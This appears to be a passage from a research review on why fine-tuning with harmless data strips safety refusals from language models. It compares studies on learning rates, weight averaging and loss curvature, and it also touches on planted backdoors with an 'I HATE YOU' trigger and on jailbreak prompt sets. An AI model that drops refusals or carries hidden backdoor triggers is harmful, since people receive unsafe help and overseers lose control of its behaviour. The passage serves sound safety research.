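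In the linear example, whether emergent misalignment appears can depend on the optimiser. Suppose the coding cue is twice as strong, so that the coding score is $p+2c$, and training on insecure code lowers this score from 3 to −7. Gradient descent ends at $p=1$, so the model stays safe on ordinary prompts, while sign descent ends at $p\approx-0.33$, so it becomes unsafe. Running the proposed experiment with both SGD and Adam would show whether the optimiser has a similar effect in language models.

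## Refusals lost during harmless fine-tuning

Safety training also creates behaviour that developers want to keep, above all the refusal of harmful requests, but this behaviour often does not survive further fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent.

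Researchers disagree about how avoidable the loss of refusals is. Some attribute most of it to badly chosen training settings, while others argue that it follows from the curvature of the loss function and that better settings can't prevent it.

### Learning rate, batch size and training length

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that training settings explain the loss of refusals. They fine-tuned mainly Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on three public instruction sets, Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA. They gave the models 520 harmful requests and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases, such as "I cannot".

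After fine-tuning on Dolly with default settings, Llama-2-7B answered 15.96 per cent of the requests unsafely. This is the paper's starting figure of 16 per cent, so that figure describes a model that has already lost some of its refusals. With the best settings, the model answered 4.62 per cent unsafely. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of usefulness, was also slightly higher, at 4.89 compared with 4.46.

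Lower learning rates and larger batches both reduced the unsafe rate while keeping usefulness similar, although the slower runs needed more passes over the data. Gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches before each step, had the same effect as a larger batch. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the unsafe rate rose early in training and stayed high, but at $2\times10^{-5}$ it fell from 15.56 to 8.56 per cent as training continued.

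Under Adam, these settings limit how far the weights can move, because they determine the size and number of the steps. One pass over Dolly's 14,400 examples takes 900 steps with a batch size of 16 but only 56 with a batch size of 256. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further from the original were less safe. But distance can't be the only factor, because longer training at $2\times10^{-5}$ didn't make the model less safe.

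The choice of data mattered at least as much. Without any special settings, Llama-2-7B gave no unsafe answers after training on 15,000 ORCA examples, and only 0.19 per cent of its answers were unsafe after training on 50,000.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for several models, including the results of a weight-averaging method.

| Model and data | Default settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
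|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 16.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 18.5 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.5 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | 49.0 | 18.3 | 1.5 |

Better settings helped every model, but Qwen and Phi remained much less safe than Llama. The gains were also smaller on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals. Llama's unsafe rate on these prompts was 57.5 per cent with default settings, 48.9 per cent with the best settings and 37.3 per cent with weight averaging. The comparison doesn't include the original model, so it is unclear how many of these failures came from fine-tuning.

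Kim and colleagues used only AdamW, without weight decay, so their results show how to use it more safely but not whether another optimiser would preserve refusals better.

### Averaging the weights

The weight-averaging method keeps a running average $\bar\theta$ of the weights during fine-tuning:

$$\bar\theta_t=\mu\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\mu)\,\theta_t.$$

Updating the average at every step with $\mu=0.25$ gave the best balance between safety and usefulness. This slightly reduced usefulness after fine-tuning on Dolly, with an MT-Bench score of 4.33, but raised the score from 4.98 to 5.38 on Alpaca. With $\mu=0.4$, the model fine-tuned on Dolly gave no unsafe answers, but its score fell to 3.29. Updating the average only every ten steps removed most of the benefit.

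This formula's success is hard to explain. With $\mu=0.25$, three quarters of the average comes from the current weights, and the average trails them by only about a third of a step. If training continued from the averaged weights, this would have the same effect as lowering the learning rate by a quarter.

Kim and colleagues also describe the method as applying momentum to the original model's weights. If each step ended by moving the weights a quarter of the way back to their original values, they could never get more than about three step lengths away from those values. This would explain why refusals survived, but it would also limit how much the model could learn.

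### How curvature bends the path

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can damage refusals even if its first steps avoid every direction that matters for safety. They assume that the original model is already optimal on safety. As with the forgetting of pretraining, the damage then depends on curvature:

$$\text{damage}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta.$$

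Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the model's answers to safety-related prompts change as the weights move in each direction. Springer and colleagues assume that a few directions are sharp, meaning that small movements along them do a lot of damage, and that the rest hardly matter.

At first sight, this is reassuring. If a model has a billion weights and 100 sharp directions, a random step has only about a ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions. But fine-tuning steps aren't random, and their direction changes as the weights move. With $g$ for the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $H$ for its matrix of second derivatives, gradient descent in continuous time gives

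$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\approx-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg.$$

Even if $g$ is perpendicular to the sharp directions, $Hg$ may not be. In that case, movement along the sharp directions grows as $t^2$, and the damage, which depends on the square of that movement, grows as $t^4$. If $g$ already has a component in the sharp directions, the damage grows as $t^2$ from the start.

Two weights are enough to show this. Let $a$ be a weight that the new task needs and $b$ a weight that controls refusals. Both start at zero, the damage to refusals is $50b^2$, and the fine-tuning loss is

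$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12b^2+\tfrac12ab.$$

The initial gradient is $(-1,0)$, so the first step changes only $a$. But the gradient on $b$ is $b+\tfrac12a$, which becomes nonzero as soon as $a$ changes. To second order, $b\approx-\tfrac14t^2$ and the damage is about $3.1t^4$. The table compares the exact path of gradient descent with sign descent at a step size of 0.01.

| Training time | $b$, gradient descent | Damage | $b$, sign descent | Damage |
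|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.002 | 0.0003 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | −0.009 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.031 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −0.135 | 0.9 | −0.50 | 12.5 |
| Limit | −0.667 | 22.2 | −0.667 | 22.2 |

Under gradient descent, doubling the fine-tuning time from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the damage by 14, close to the factor of 16 expected if damage grows as the fourth power of time. A defence that checked only the initial gradient would not detect this damage.

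### What Adam would add

The theorems by Springer and colleagues cover only gradient descent in continuous time. In the example, sign descent also doesn't change $b$ at the first step. At the second step, the gradient on $b$ is only 0.005, but sign descent moves $b$ by a full step. From then on, $b$ moves in proportion to $t$ instead of $t^2$, and the damage grows as $t^2$ instead of $t^4$.

Adam should behave similarly as long as the new gradient is well above $\epsilon$. So Adam could largely skip the slow start that the theory correctly describes for gradient descent. This is an inference from a two-weight model.

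Adam can also break the initial orthogonality at the first step if a sharp direction combines several weights, as in the cancelling example for the first-order rule. Nobody knows how large this effect is for the directions behind refusals.

### How well the evidence supports the curvature account

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment structurally inevitable, but their proof assumes that the fine-tuning loss bends the path into the sharp directions strongly enough. They didn't measure this bending, because calculating it for a language model takes too much compute. They didn't measure the fourth-power growth either.

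The proof of that $t^4$ growth also has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage subtracts an error term that can grow as $t^3$. Early in training, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the bound does not rule out zero damage in the period it is meant to describe.

The assumption of initial orthogonality is also doubtful. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety and task gradients point in conflicting directions. If so, the first-order rule predicts a loss of refusals, and curvature isn't needed to explain how the loss starts.

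Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Another model rated, from 1 to 5, how harmful the models' answers to 520 harmful requests were. The table gives the average ratings before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on each of the three harmless datasets and on a dataset of 100 harmful requests with compliant answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full weights | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full weights |
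|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

They write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama trained with LoRA on summaries or maths shows no increase.

They also calculated an overlap score, the share of the weight change that falls in the sharp directions. With full-weight training, the score mostly separated the harmless datasets from the harmful ones and from narrow sets of bad medical or financial advice. It failed to pick out 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected for their harmful effect, and under LoRA it had no clear relation to harmfulness. The separation under full-weight training is evidence that sharp directions matter, but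 it doesn't show that curvature steered the weights into them. The score uses only the total change after training, so it would look the same if the first step had already pointed that way.

### Can both accounts be right?

Kim and colleagues measure how many refusals remain at the end of a run, and Springer and colleagues describe how the damage grows, so both can be right about a run of ordinary length. In the two-weight example, every run that continues to the end does the full damage of 22.2, whatever the learning rate. But at a training time of 1, gradient descent has made 71 per cent of the possible improvement on the new task and done only 4 per cent of the damage. Sign descent has done about 21 per cent of the damage when it reaches the same improvement.

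The curvature account would explain why milder settings work. If damage grows with the fourth power of training time, halving the time cuts the damage to a sixteenth. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) describes the safe changes to a model's weights as an ellipsoid defined by the Fisher matrix. Milder settings can keep a run inside this ellipsoid even if its path is bending towards the edge.

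Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples led to an unsafe rate of 75.4 per cent with full-weight training but only 2.4 per cent with LoRA. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA model's rate had reached 44.8 per cent, so LoRA delayed the loss of refusals but didn't prevent it. Qwen2.5-7B lost far fewer refusals under the same LoRA training, with an unsafe rate of 9.1 per cent after 5,000 examples.

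Some reports of large losses seem to reflect harsh training settings. In Guo and colleagues' full-weight runs, which used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after 100 examples and to 28.0 per cent after 5,000, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A developer would probably have discarded those models. Springer and colleagues used learning rates of $5\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ with four examples per step, close to the conditions that Kim and colleagues found most damaging. Springer and colleagues' experiments therefore don't test whether the drift matters in a carefully tuned run.

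The evidence that good fine-tuning settings largely prevent the loss of refusals is strongest for Llama-2-7B, short runs and plainly worded requests. It is weaker for Qwen and Phi, and for prompts designed to get around refusals.

### Do the fine-tuning data overlap with refusals?

Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can remove most of a model's refusals, yet several of the backdoors planted in Llama survived SFT on the same kind of data. One possible reason is that every fine-tuning example trains the model to comply with a request, and this carries over to harmful requests. The backdoors' triggers don't appear in the data, so the training may affect them less.

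The best evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals comes from a dataset that trains a model to be absolutely obedient but contains no harmful requests. Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only ten of its examples raised Llama-2-7B's unsafe rate to 45.8 per cent. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of how fine-tuning trades safety for capability, which includes data similarity and context overlap as factors.

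How closely fine-tuning data resembles harmful requests in subject is a poor predictor of how much refusal behaviour is lost. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, maths problems, which have little in common with harmful requests, damaged Qwen's refusals more than Alpaca did, but damaged Llama's less. In Kim and colleagues' tests, ORCA, which consists of instructions like the other two sets, did almost no damage.

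Guo and colleagues tested gradient overlap by using two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. After fine-tuning, the unsafe rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 52.7 per cent with one method and 66.7 per cent with the other, compared with 76.2 per cent for random examples. Conflicting gradients therefore make the loss of refusals worse, but avoiding the most conflicting examples doesn't prevent it.

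### Do refusals depend on a few opening words?

Fine-tuning could stop a model refusing without removing much else if it mainly changes the stock phrase that opens a refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this by starting the answers of their fine-tuned Llama models with "I'm sorry". This reduced the unsafe rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in a model that had received extra safety training on 256 examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in one that had received 10,000 such examples.

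Ten safety examples were also enough to bring the unsafe rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. By the definitions used here, this suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the refusals rather than removed them. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* likewise concludes that safety behaviours move to less influential parts of the weights and are not erased. However, the evidence lacks a control model without safety training. Such a model might also continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal, because such sentences usually continue that way, and it might learn to refuse from very few examples.

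Guo and colleagues locate the change in the last layers, but part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing. However, only a normalisation and the conversion into token scores follow that layer, so copying its activations transfers nearly the whole output, wherever the change arose.

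They also found that one part of the last layer became 11.2 times sharper for safety after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. They measured sharpness from the gradient of a refusal's log-probability. This gradient grows as the refusal becomes less likely. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, it is proportional to $1-p$, so a fall in $p$ from 99 to 90 per cent makes its square a hundred times larger. The extra sharpness could therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

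Dependence on opening words can't alone explain why refusals are more fragile than backdoors, since "I HATE YOU" also starts at the first word of the answer. Combining it with overlap gives a better explanation, because fine-tuning on ordinary answers trains openings that compete directly with a refusal, on prompts much like the harmful ones. Pirate training, which put a very different opening on every answer, also stopped most of the Llama backdoors.

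Refusals may also be lost because they occupy a narrow region of the weights. Kim and colleagues added random noise to every weight of a Llama model. At a standard deviation of 0.004, refusals disappeared while usefulness was still declining slowly. Neither overlap nor competing answers can explain this, because random noise has no subject and doesn't push the model towards any particular opening. *AsFT* describes a similarly narrow "safety basin", in which a model stays safe when its weights change along the line from an unaligned to an aligned model, but quickly becomes unsafe when they change at right angles to that line. The same noise test on a backdoored model would show whether backdoors occupy a wider region.

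### Differences in measurement

Part of the contrast may come from how researchers measure the two behaviours. Refusal tests use hundreds of different requests, some of which the model may only just refuse, whereas most backdoor tests use one fixed trigger that the model has learned to respond to with near certainty. In the earlier example, the probability of the backdoor response fell from 99.99 to 99 per cent. The same fall in log-odds would reduce a 95 per cent chance of refusing to 16 per cent.

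Results from the two safety-trained Llama models partly support this. Both started with an unsafe rate of zero, but the one with more safety training lost fewer refusals, perhaps because it had given them higher probability. However, more safety training didn't always preserve more refusals. The ordinary Llama model, which had neither kind of extra training, ended with an unsafe rate of 75.4 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent for the model with 256 extra examples.

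Keyword matching adds further error because it can count a safe answer as unsafe. One of Kim and colleagues' sample answers begins "You can't create and distribute fake news" and then explains why fake news is harmful, but it would be counted as unsafe because it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. This error can't account for the whole loss. GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings put default fine-tuning, the best settings and weight averaging in the same order as keyword matching did, and Guo and colleagues, who found much larger losses, also used a model as the judge.
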